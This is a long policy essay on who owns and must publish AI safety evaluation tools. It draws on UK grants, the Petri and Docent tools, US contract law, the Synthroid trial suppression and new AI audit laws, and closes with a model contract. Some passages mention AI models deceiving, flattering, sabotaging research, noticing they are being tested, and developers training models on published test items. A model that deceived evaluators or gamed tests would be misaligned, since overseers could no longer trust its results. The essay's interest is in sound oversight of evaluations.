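The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate its tests. It planned to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. In May 2024 it reported that several models, which it didn't name, had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

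Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination and misuse, but neither reason applies to withholding a model's name. Without the name, the public could learn roughly what the technology could do but not which company's product had that ability.

The institute has since been more open about some models. It published findings that named Anthropic's Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It still shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Because the institute has no regulatory power, it has to stay on good terms with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, as METR does.

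### Grants that leave ownership with the recipient

The institute also pays others to develop tools. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) sets out the terms for grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI risks. Recipients own what they create. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to share their results publicly and must release any software under an open-source licence. They can get an exception if UKRI, the public research funder that helped run the programme, agrees in writing.

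These terms are close to what a public funder should want, because the recipient can build a business on the work and everyone else can use the code. But they set no deadline for release, and they suit a harness better than a benchmark. Test questions would probably count among the "intellectual assets" that recipients must try to share, so someone writing a held-out test would need a written exception, preferably before starting.

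The institute's later Challenge Fund sets the recipient's duties in each grant agreement. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. A funder that pays this way can enforce release simply by making publication of the code the final milestone and withholding the last payment until then.

### Petri and Docent

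Developers and non-profits release safety tools too. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 to test models for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. An auditor model simulates a situation and talks to the model under test, then a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

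In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. Anthropic said the transfer would help people across the industry see Petri's results as neutral. That seems a good reason, because a rival would be right to worry about a test if Anthropic could rewrite the scoring whenever Claude did badly.

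Petri's code is public, but outside evaluators can't necessarily repeat Anthropic's tests because they may lack the instructions and supporting software that a developer uses when it deploys a model. Anthropic built an add-on that can run Petri with these because models often detect that they are being tested. Publishing the test scenarios also lets developers train models on them. Petri's auditor improvises each conversation, which makes memorising answers less useful, but a model could still learn to recognise the type of test.

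Transluce maintains Docent, which summarises and searches the transcripts that AI agents produce and groups similar ones together. Some users also run it on records from training to look for unwanted behaviour. The code is public, but the transcripts belong to whoever ran the agents. If Transluce's staff use Docent while embedded at OpenAI, they won't need permission to keep using it afterwards, because the code is already public, though they may need permission to reuse any improvements they write there.

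### How US federal contracts divide rights

The US government has for decades paid for software and research that it doesn't own. Its general rule on data is clause 52.227-14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. "Data" here means recorded information of any kind, including software. Agencies began rewriting the rulebook in 2025, so anyone relying on the clause should check the version in their own contract.

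Suppose an agency pays an evaluator to write 500 hacking problems and a program to run them. The evaluator also supplies a scheduling program it wrote earlier at its own expense.

The government gets "unlimited rights" in the problems and the new program because the evaluator first produced them under the contract. The government can use, change, copy and publish them for any purpose, and let others do the same. The evaluator can also use and publish them unless the contract says otherwise. The evaluator generally needs the agency's written permission to claim copyright, except in articles for academic or technical journals.

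The evaluator can keep much more control over the old scheduling program. It can withhold the program or, if the contract requires delivery, supply it with a notice that limits what the agency may do with it. If the evaluator forgets the notice, the clause treats the government as having unlimited rights, and the evaluator normally has six months to ask for a correction.

An agency can also unintentionally lose its right to publish a new program by letting the evaluator claim copyright in it, because the standard licence the government then gets doesn't include distributing copies to the public. An agency that wants the program released should therefore allow this only if the evaluator agrees to an open licence.

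A different clause, 52.227-17, covers "special works" that the government wants to control. The contractor needs written permission to publish what it produces, and it must transfer the copyright if the agency tells it to. The clause would suit a test full of hazardous biology, and its terms are fairly similar to OpenAI's for FrontierMath.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs inventions made under federal contracts. An evaluator that invents a new interpretability method under such a contract must tell the agency, and then has up to two years to decide whether to keep title. If it keeps title, it must apply for a patent, usually within a year. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention or have contractors use it on its behalf, but the evaluator can still charge everyone else for using it. Agencies may also keep the invention secret for a reasonable time while the evaluator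 applies for the patent, so public funding, like private funding, can delay publication.

The Act allows an agency to require the owner to grant licenses to others in some cases, such as when the owner isn't meeting a health or safety need. No agency used this power in the Act's first four decades, so a funder that wants other evaluators to have the method would do better to require this in the contract.

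Bayh-Dole doesn't take ownership of an invention away from the person who made it. The Supreme Court settled this in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011). A Stanford researcher had promised to assign his future inventions to the university, then signed an agreement that immediately assigned them to a company. Stanford lost its patent suit against the company's successor. An evaluator should therefore have its staff sign agreements that transfer their inventions immediately, rather than promise to transfer them later.

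Under defence contracts, when the Pentagon and a contractor both pay to develop software that isn't a commercial product, the government normally gets "government purpose rights" for five years. It can use the software and give it to other contractors working for the government, but only the developer can sell it commercially. After that, the government's rights become unlimited. If the Pentagon alone pays for development, it has unlimited rights from the start.

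Five years is a reasonable period for a harness, which people can keep updating. It is far too long for most benchmarks, since OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after eighteen months. But the parties can agree on a different period. Private funders could copy the idea. For instance, a developer could have sole use of a new test for one year, after which the evaluator could license it to anyone.

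### Rights to use, and duties to publish

| Terms | Who usually owns new work | What the government can do | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic safety grant | Recipient | Use the software under its open licence, like anyone else | Software, yes; other results, with reasonable effort |
| US general data clause | Contractor, if the agency lets it claim copyright | Use it for any purpose; publish it too, unless the contractor has copyright in software | No |
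| US special works clause | Government, if it asks for the copyright | Use and publish it | No, and the contractor needs permission to |
| Bayh-Dole | Contractor, if it keeps title | Use the invention for government work | No, though a patent describes the invention |
| Defence software with mixed funding | Contractor | Use it for government purposes, then for anything after five years | No |

A payer that only needs to run a test can buy the right to run it without owning it. The federal government has accepted such terms for work ranging from research reports to weapons software, which weakens the argument that OpenAI had to own FrontierMath to benefit from it.

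The American terms in the table also do little to give the public access to tools. An agency with unlimited rights in a harness may never ask the contractor to deliver the code, or may keep it on a server that nobody outside the agency can reach. A test written by federal employees has no copyright under US law, so anyone with a copy may share it, but the agency can keep the only copy. The SHARE IT Act, passed in 2024, requires agencies to share custom-written code with one another, but not with the public. A funder that wants the public to have a tool has to require release separately, as the British grants do for software.

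### Why governments might pay

The economic argument for public funding is that a test can cost a lot to build and almost nothing to copy. Write *C* for the cost of building it and *Bᵢ* for its value to user *i*. The test is worth building once if

Σ *Bᵢ* > *C*

But a user acting alone will pay only if its own *Bᵢ* exceeds *C*. If a harness costs £2 million to build and twenty organisations each value it at £300,000, none would build it alone, even though it would be worth £6 million to them together. If each valued it at £2.5 million, all twenty might build their own, spending £40 million in total when they could have shared one version for £2 million.

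There is some evidence of this duplication. The institute says every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of the same infrastructure from scratch, and Apollo's switch to Inspect suggests that at least one team had been doing work it could have shared. The other failure is harder to show because there is no record of the tests that nobody builds. Private money does pay for some public tools, since Anthropic paid for Petri and OpenAI for SWE-bench Verified. A developer can gain goodwill and a widely accepted measure of its progress by releasing such a tool, but it has less reason to pay for a test that is likely to make its own models look dangerous.

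The argument also leaves out maintenance after the launch. Ten new versions of Inspect came out in September 2026 alone. Inspect Evals grew from about 90 tests to more than 200 in a year, and each one can break when the underlying software changes. In 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff. It got enough for 1.2, down from 1.5, partly because the price now had to include VAT. Arcadia expected to have under 45 of the 68 engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions on time.

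Arcadia then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where individuals direct donors' money to projects. It got the money, but two of the people who provided it said a larger funder should take over. Meanwhile, some users at the British and American institutes didn't trust the tests and were checking them themselves, so a lack of maintenance was bringing back the duplicated work that the shared tool was supposed to prevent.

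The sums are tiny next to the institute's £360 million in government funding, so this looks more like a failure of priorities than a shortage of money. Other governments have less to spend. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, although that is for one year and the British figure apparently covers several. Public programmes also may not be repeated. The institute's Alignment Project offered research grants of up to £1 million, but a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Any budget for a public tool should include several years of maintenance and the cost of replacing a company's sales income if it gives up licences.

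The premise that copying is almost free doesn't hold for secret test questions, because each extra copy adds to the risk of contamination or misuse. The argument still supports using public money to write such tests, since the public benefits from the results, but it doesn't support releasing the questions.

### Choosing who should build a test

Thurnherr and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere offer a way to decide which tests a government should develop itself. They first identify who has the expertise, money, secret information and access to models that a test requires. They then choose among those candidates by speed, independence and how easily a public body could check the work.

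In their examples, they would have a government institute build the test of whether a model will give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to test whether a model helps novices with information that isn't classified, and possibly require AI companies to build such tests as well. They would do the same for cyber-attack tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

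Paying several groups to measure the same risk can be worth the money when nobody knows how best to measure it, even though it may look wasteful under the public-good argument. If three groups use different methods and all find that a model helps novices, the result is more convincing than one group's. The groups can still save money by running their tests on the same harness.

Thurnherr and colleagues write that one drawback of government-built tests is that they don't encourage other organisations to develop their own. Inspect has had the opposite effect because the institute released it in a form that others could build on, and Thurnherr and colleagues recommend publishing more tools like it. How much a government project helps other evaluators therefore depends on its licence as well as on who wrote the code.

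The scheme by Thurnherr and colleagues doesn't cover ownership, and one of its four approaches includes very different deals. It groups grants from AI companies with grants from governments because a third party does the work independently in both cases. Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath would therefore fall in the same group as the British institute's grants. But OpenAI ended up owning the FrontierMath problems, whereas the institute's grantees own their work and must publish their software.

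## Clinical trials: how a paying sponsor lost the power to suppress results

In medicine too, the company that sells a product often pays for the study of how well it works. Such a company could once use its contract with the researchers to stop them from publishing an unfavorable result. Journals, universities and the US Congress have since taken away most of that power, at least formally.

### The Synthroid trial

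Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of its own. It dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, helped by its manufacturer's claim that rival tablets weren't equivalent. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, about comparing Synthroid with three competitors. According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, Dong had already published a letter rating Synthroid among the better products, and both sides expected Synthroid to perform best.

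The contract set out the experiment and statistical analysis in detail. It also made Dong's data confidential and barred her from publishing any of it without the company's written consent. Dong assumed the clause was routine. Her university prohibited such clauses, but it had no general system for reviewing research contracts centrally, and nobody stopped her from signing.

Twenty-two women took part, all with normal hormone levels on their existing dose of levothyroxine. Each woman took Synthroid, one rival brand and two cheaper generics in random order, for six weeks each. This design, called a crossover trial, compares each patient with herself, so differences between patients matter less. The main investigators didn't know which product was which until they finished the analysis.

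The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts two products as bioequivalent if the body absorbs them at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent. Its standard requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) reported a range of 0.95 to 1.07 and concluded that most patients could use the four products it compared interchangeably.

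Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, had these results by the end of 1990. It spent the next four years attacking the study, including statistical methods it had agreed to beforehand. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong's group sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994, and JAMA accepted it that November after five experts reviewed it. Dong withdrew it twelve days before its publication date in January 1995. A university lawyer had told her earlier that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one said the university wouldn't defend the authors if Boots sued.

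Boots's drug business was up for sale at the time. The German company BASF bought it in March 1995 for $1.4 billion and made it part of a subsidiary, Knoll. That year three company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, *Limitations of Levothyroxine Bioequivalence Evaluation* (Mayor, Orlando and Kurtz, 1995), without crediting her group. They reached the opposite conclusion by subtracting the hormone already in each patient's blood.

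The subtraction matters because it can change how similar two tablets appear. Suppose one tablet brings a patient's hormone level to 100 units and another brings it to 95, a ratio of 0.95. If she already had 60 units before taking either tablet, the first added 40 and the second 35, and the ratio falls to about 0.88. Dong's group thought the correction inappropriate, partly because it gave some negative hormone levels. The objection wasn't absurd, though. In 2004 three endocrinologists' professional groups criticised the FDA's method partly because it ignored hormone the body makes, according to *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine*. But a disagreement like this is a reason to publish the study with the criticism beside it.

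The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. Knoll's president told the newspaper that he had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. The company had supported its claims of superiority with a short study of healthy volunteers and had not disclosed Dong's results, which came from a more suitable study. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block publication. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, unchanged in content, alongside letters from both sides.

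Dong's group estimated that Americans would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generics, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). At that rate, six years of delay would have cost about $2.1 billion, although doctors wouldn't have switched that many patients immediately. Synthroid users sued, and the company offered to settle for nearly $100 million, The Nation reported. That is about 5% of the estimated cost, so the threat of a lawsuit probably wouldn't deter another company from suppressing results.

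### How medicine changed the rules

Contracts that gave sponsors some control over publication were common, though Boots's clause was unusually strong. Rennie cites a survey of joint university-industry research centres in which 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both, so 58% allowed at least one. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of withheld and distorted results, lists Synthroid as one case among many. The reforms that followed were a response to this wider problem.

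University contracts can replace the sponsor's veto with a fixed delay. The University of California's policy gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if someone was filing a patent application. If Dong's contract had followed that policy and she had sent Boots a draft on 2 January 1991, she could have submitted it to a journal without Boots's agreement by early February, or by early April with the patent extension.

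The university had this policy while Boots was blocking the paper, so a policy alone isn't enough. Somebody has to read each contract before the researcher signs it, and the institution has to be willing to defend the researcher in court. Rennie thought the university could have asked a judge to rule on whether the clause was reasonable.

A fixed delay also needs an exception for safety risks, because even 30 days may be too long to wait when patients are still taking the drug. Nancy Olivieri, who was testing a drug to remove excess iron from the body, came to believe that it was losing its effect and might be harming patients. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, but she presented her results at a medical meeting over its objections and then feared a lawsuit.

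Journal editors made researchers' independence a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors discussed Dong's case in 1996. In 2001 its journals announced that they wouldn't publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They said they might also ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data and took responsibility for the analysis.

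This constrains even a company that would be happy for the journals to reject an unfavorable study, because the company signs the contract before it knows the result. It will want the study in a leading journal if the drug does well, so it has to give the researchers their freedom at the start, and they still have that freedom if the drug does badly.

Registration works in a similar way. Since 2005 the editors have required researchers to register a trial before the first participant enrols, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The entry describes the trial and the main outcomes the researchers plan to measure, so outsiders know that the trial exists and can ask what happened to it. Boots first mentioned Dong's study to the FDA in 1995, more than four years after receiving the results, although the company and the agency had been corresponding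 about the evidence for Synthroid. The FDA could have found the study itself in a public registry.

Naming the outcomes in advance also stops a sponsor from choosing the most flattering ones later. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A paper that reported only the successful outcome would look convincing. Readers who could see the other 19 in the registry would be much harder to fool.

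In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress added a legal duty for researchers to register a covered trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must generally post summary results within a year of the primary completion date, when they collect the last data on the main outcome. The results go into tables covering who took part, how many dropped out, the main and secondary outcomes, and any harmful effects (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). The duty also applies to unsuccessful trials and to drugs that never reach the market.

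These tables must be posted even if no journal is interested or the researchers give up on publishing, and a private contract can't waive that duty. The law also makes one party, usually the sponsor, responsible for reporting each trial, so a company and its contractor can't each leave it to the other.

The duty doesn't cover observational studies or phase 1 trials, the early tests that mostly examine safety and dosage. If the FDA classed a comparison like Dong's as phase 1, its results could still stay private. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site in July 2024 fell outside the law.

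### How well the duty to report works

Compliance has been poor. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials it could identify as due to report results under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. By September 2019, the responsible parties had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share stopped improving in July 2018.

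After allowing for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities had. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Once a trial was overdue, however, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company ran it. One possible reason is that universities often miss deadlines through disorganisation and catch up later, while a company that misses one has more often decided not to report, but these data can't confirm that.

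More recent figures are only a little better. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered had no results on the site, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data. The two analyses chose their trials differently, so the improvement is uncertain. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average time to post results was still over a year for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

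Even so, the law has probably helped. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at one class of diabetes drug and found results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the duty covered. Of the other 687, 177 had results, or about a quarter. The gap is too large to dismiss, though part of it may reflect who ran the trials, since companies posted results more often than other sponsors.

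DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement probably caused the poor compliance. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in 2021 and another to Ocugen in 2022. Both companies then posted their results. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It had not yet collected any fines, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October.

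The fines might not deter a large company anyway. At $10,000 a day, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million, or about 0.6% of annual sales in the market that Synthroid dominated. The Acceleron and Ocugen cases suggest that a formal notice to a named company can work without a fine, though two cases aren't much evidence.

Outsiders have done some of the monitoring. Because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. A small research group can do this cheaply, but only because the law requires sponsors to register their trials, so outsiders can find out which trials exist and check for missing results.

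### What carries over to AI evaluation

An AI developer that pays for a test has the same conflict of interest that Boots had. It hopes for a particular result, it can often control what the researchers publish, and customers and governments rely on the findings. It can also publish its own version first, as Boots's employees did with Dong's data. However, three important differences affect the four remedies unequally.

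Trial results rarely reveal a company's core trade secrets. A competitor who sees a table showing that four tablets raise hormone levels equally doesn't learn how to make any of them. But an embedded evaluator's evidence can include details of a model's design or training.

Registration still works despite this difference if the entry can refer to an unreleased model by a code name. Fixed delays also work, because they give a developer time to point out secrets, and so do summary results, because they rarely contain secrets. The editors' principle applies only in part. An evaluator should have access to all the relevant data, but it can't be free to publish everything it sees, which is why the agreements of autumn 2026 contain redaction terms.

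Medicine has had to allow some secrecy too. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't disclose whether a trial is part of a new drug application. A sponsor can also get a certificate of delay for a product that the FDA hasn't yet approved, and 666 overdue trials had one in the 2019 data. The certificate has a time limit, and the registry grants it, not the sponsor. This arrangement would be a good model for results about unreleased AI models, which a developer may want to keep private indefinitely.

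*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending different versions of a report to different readers. The developer and an oversight body would get everything. The public would get a standardized statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. The developer could protect its secrets but couldn't suppress important findings. The public statement would have to include scores and failure rates to be as useful as a trial's results table, because readers would learn very little from an overall result of "satisfactory".

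The second difference is that publishing a trial doesn't make its tests less useful. A blood test for thyroid hormone works just as well after everyone has read about it, whereas publishing a benchmark's questions risks contamination. Fixed delays and summary results would still work for AI evaluations, since neither requires releasing the questions. Registration needs more care. If an evaluator publicly registers in January that a March test will cover a particular kind of deception, the developer has two months to train its model to pass.

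An evaluator could instead give its full plan to a trusted third party and publish only the general subject. It could also post a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the file would produce a different code, but a developer couldn't reconstruct the questions from it. After the test, the third party could confirm that the evaluator had used the questions and scoring rules it first chose. Kalkar and colleagues also want a plan on record before testing starts, with reasons for any later change. They would let evaluators run tests outside the plan if the report distinguished them from the planned ones. Evaluators need that freedom because an AI agent may misbehave in a way nobody anticipated.

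The third difference is market entry. A company normally can't sell a new drug in the US until the FDA approves it, while a developer can generally release an AI model without a regulator's permission. A sponsor that expects to need approval for its next drug has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, and some evidence suggests that this gives the FDA useful influence. When the FDA approved drugs on condition that the company did further studies, companies completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*.

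Synthroid is closer to AI than most drugs are because it was sold in a market that Rennie called "essentially unregulated". Older thyroid preparations had been exempt from the laws on safety and effectiveness, and the FDA had no approved standards for comparing levothyroxine tablets. The FDA still put pressure on Knoll by objecting to how it promoted the drug. Regulators could use a similar power against an AI developer that advertises a good safety result while withholding a bad one, even if they have no say over the model's release.

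The parties can write fixed delays into any contract, whether or not a regulator controls market entry. A legal duty to register evaluations and post results could also work without that control, but the penalties would have to be large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. The editors' rule is the hardest to reproduce, because a developer can announce a favourable score on a livestream without a journal. Evaluators could serve the same purpose if the few groups that developers most want to hire all refused contracts that give the developer a veto, but a developer could still hire a less scrupulous evaluator.

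The one-year deadline would have to be much shorter for AI evaluation. Thyroid tablets change little in a year, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in that time. The University of California's 30-day limit would suit AI evaluation better, with an extension for fixing security faults instead of the one for patents.

None of these rules transfers ownership of the instruments. Under them, Boots could have kept all its patents and trademarks but could not have stopped Dong from publishing. If the same rules had applied to FrontierMath, OpenAI would have had to register its December 2024 test of o3 and post both scores, with the number of problems and the amount of computing power used for each. OpenAI would still own the problems and could refuse to share them with other developers.

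## Current rules for AI evaluators, and a contract that would require release

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to require outside checks on AI developers, and the duties they have created so far cover the findings of those checks. None of these duties would have required OpenAI to release a FrontierMath problem or Irregular to publish its harness. A contractor that wants its tool released to the public still has to get that into the contract.

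### What the laws require

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Signatories publish only a summary of their own report on a model, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code doesn't oblige anyone to publish the tests.

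The Code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output. At the second they can also see some of its internal values, and at the third they can inspect and retrain it. Interpretability methods need more than the first level, so which tools anyone can try on an unreleased model will depend partly on what "appropriate" means.

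California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for evaluators, the "independent verification organization" (IVO). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. This is the closest the Act comes to making an evaluator hand over a tool, but the agency does not have to publish what it receives. An evaluator with held-out test questions should ask to submit a description instead of the questions themselves, because the Act's rule on redactions covers an IVO's annual report but not its application.

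That annual report, which goes to the agency and the Legislature, summarises the IVO's methods and describes any funding changes that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction in any published version, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These sensible rules apply to a report about the evaluator, and the Act doesn't require an IVO to publish what it finds about a model. Developers also don't have to hire an IVO.

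Developers don't have much legal incentive to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that a companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration will identify the auditors without disclosing what they found.

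Illinois's SB 315 is stricter because, from 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act. The auditor must explain each failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer therefore can't suppress an unfavourable audit the way Boots suppressed Dong's trial.

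The developer can still redact the copy it releases. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the permitted grounds as trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security. State officials also receive the redacted copy, while the developer keeps the full copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. Unless an official obtains the full copy, nobody outside the developer and the auditor will know whether the redactions were fair.

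The report must also state the audit's methodology, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, but an auditor can describe a method without releasing any tools. The audit covers the developer's compliance, and an auditor could probably complete one without running any benchmarks. The Act may still lead to release indirectly, because it requires developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties. If a developer promised in its framework to release retired test items, the auditor might well have to check whether it had done so.

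Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that an auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result, and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Read strictly, the second rule would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire.

The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues report that IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. If Congress passed the bill, developers would need evaluators by law, so evaluators could insist on better terms. The voluntary White House accord gives them no such leverage. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls".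 A developer could keep that promise without publishing the findings or the tools.

### What the voluntary standards add

One of the minimum conditions in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on access). If a developer doesn't meet every condition, an evaluator can still use the standard by reporting which ones the developer met. Transluce plans to do this at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of different evaluations.

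The other two standards come from developers. Lama Ahmad wrote one for OpenAI in September 2026. The other is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described its members' practices.

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum both support independent judgement, but neither gives assessors the final say over what they publish. OpenAI wants assessors to "reach their own conclusions" but allows developers to request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on redactions, but it expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and would give them "only the minimum information necessary".

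The two documents are weaker on funding. The Frontier Model Forum calls for sustainable funding but doesn't ask anyone to disclose who paid for an assessment. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the assessors' independence among OpenAI's principles, but no separate principle on funding.

Neither that list nor the Frontier Model Forum's report mentions ownership. Its absence from the report is odd, because one of the three uses the report describes for outside experts is designing tests for a developer's internal use. That is commissioned work, and the parties have to decide who owns the tests.

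Researchers have asked for more than current rules require. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These proposals are mainly about findings, so a contract is a better place to see how developers treat ownership.

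In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The tester either keeps its "work product" or gets a licence back from OpenAI. Either way, the excerpt gives the tester the right to use the work only for non-commercial purposes such as research and teaching, and any publication needs OpenAI's written approval. The work product and the terms of the agreement both count as confidential information.

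A tester that wrote a new harness under these terms could publish it if OpenAI agreed, but couldn't charge a rival developer for running it, even if the tester owned the copyright. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, which might well include an unpublished harness.

### A model agreement

A different contract could protect the developer's secrets and still get the tool released. Imagine that a developer pays a small non-profit $1.2 million to write a 400-item test. Each item is a programming job, and many of the jobs are impossible. An AI agent passes an item if its closing report is accurate, which on an impossible job means admitting that it failed. The agreement has nine clauses:

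1. The contractor owns the items and the harness, and gets a written assignment from everyone who writes an item.
2. The developer gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence to run the harness and 300 visible items on its own models. It may not train on the items, and it must disclose any use of them to choose between versions of a model.
3. The contractor draws the other 100 items at random and keeps them from the developer. It runs them only in an encrypted enclave or through a service that doesn't store the questions.
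4. At signing, before it recruits any item writers, the contractor publishes the developer's name, the amount paid and the terms.
5. The contractor may publish any finding after giving the developer 30 days to review the draft. For a passage about an unfixed security fault, the developer may extend this once, by up to 60 days. If the developer releases the model sooner, the contractor may publish the scores that day.
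6. The developer may redact only trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and information that the law protects. The contractor marks each redaction and gives the ground for it.
7. A referee whom both sides choose at signing settles disputes within the review period.
8. The contractor releases the harness under an open licence on delivery. It releases all the items 24 months later, or as soon as a publicly available model passes 90% of the held-out items.
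9. An independent custodian signs the agreement, holds a copy of the test and can enforce the duties to publish and release.

Clause 2 puts in writing what OpenAI promised Epoch only verbally, and also covers choosing a model based on its score. The licence is permanent because the developer will want to compare next year's model with this year's. Clause 3 is practical because OpenAI already offers some testers a service that keeps none of their data.

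The items are drawn at random, so the two sets should be about equally hard. By the formula used earlier for FrontierMath, a gap of about 10 points between a model's scores on the two sets would be statistically significant if the model passes 75% of items, compared with about 13 points for FrontierMath's original split.

Clause 4 needs an express exception to the confidentiality terms, because under OpenAI's excerpted definition, a contractor that published the terms of its agreement would breach the agreement.

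The grounds in clause 6 are similar to those in California and Illinois. They leave out the much broader "non-public information" in Transluce's agreement.

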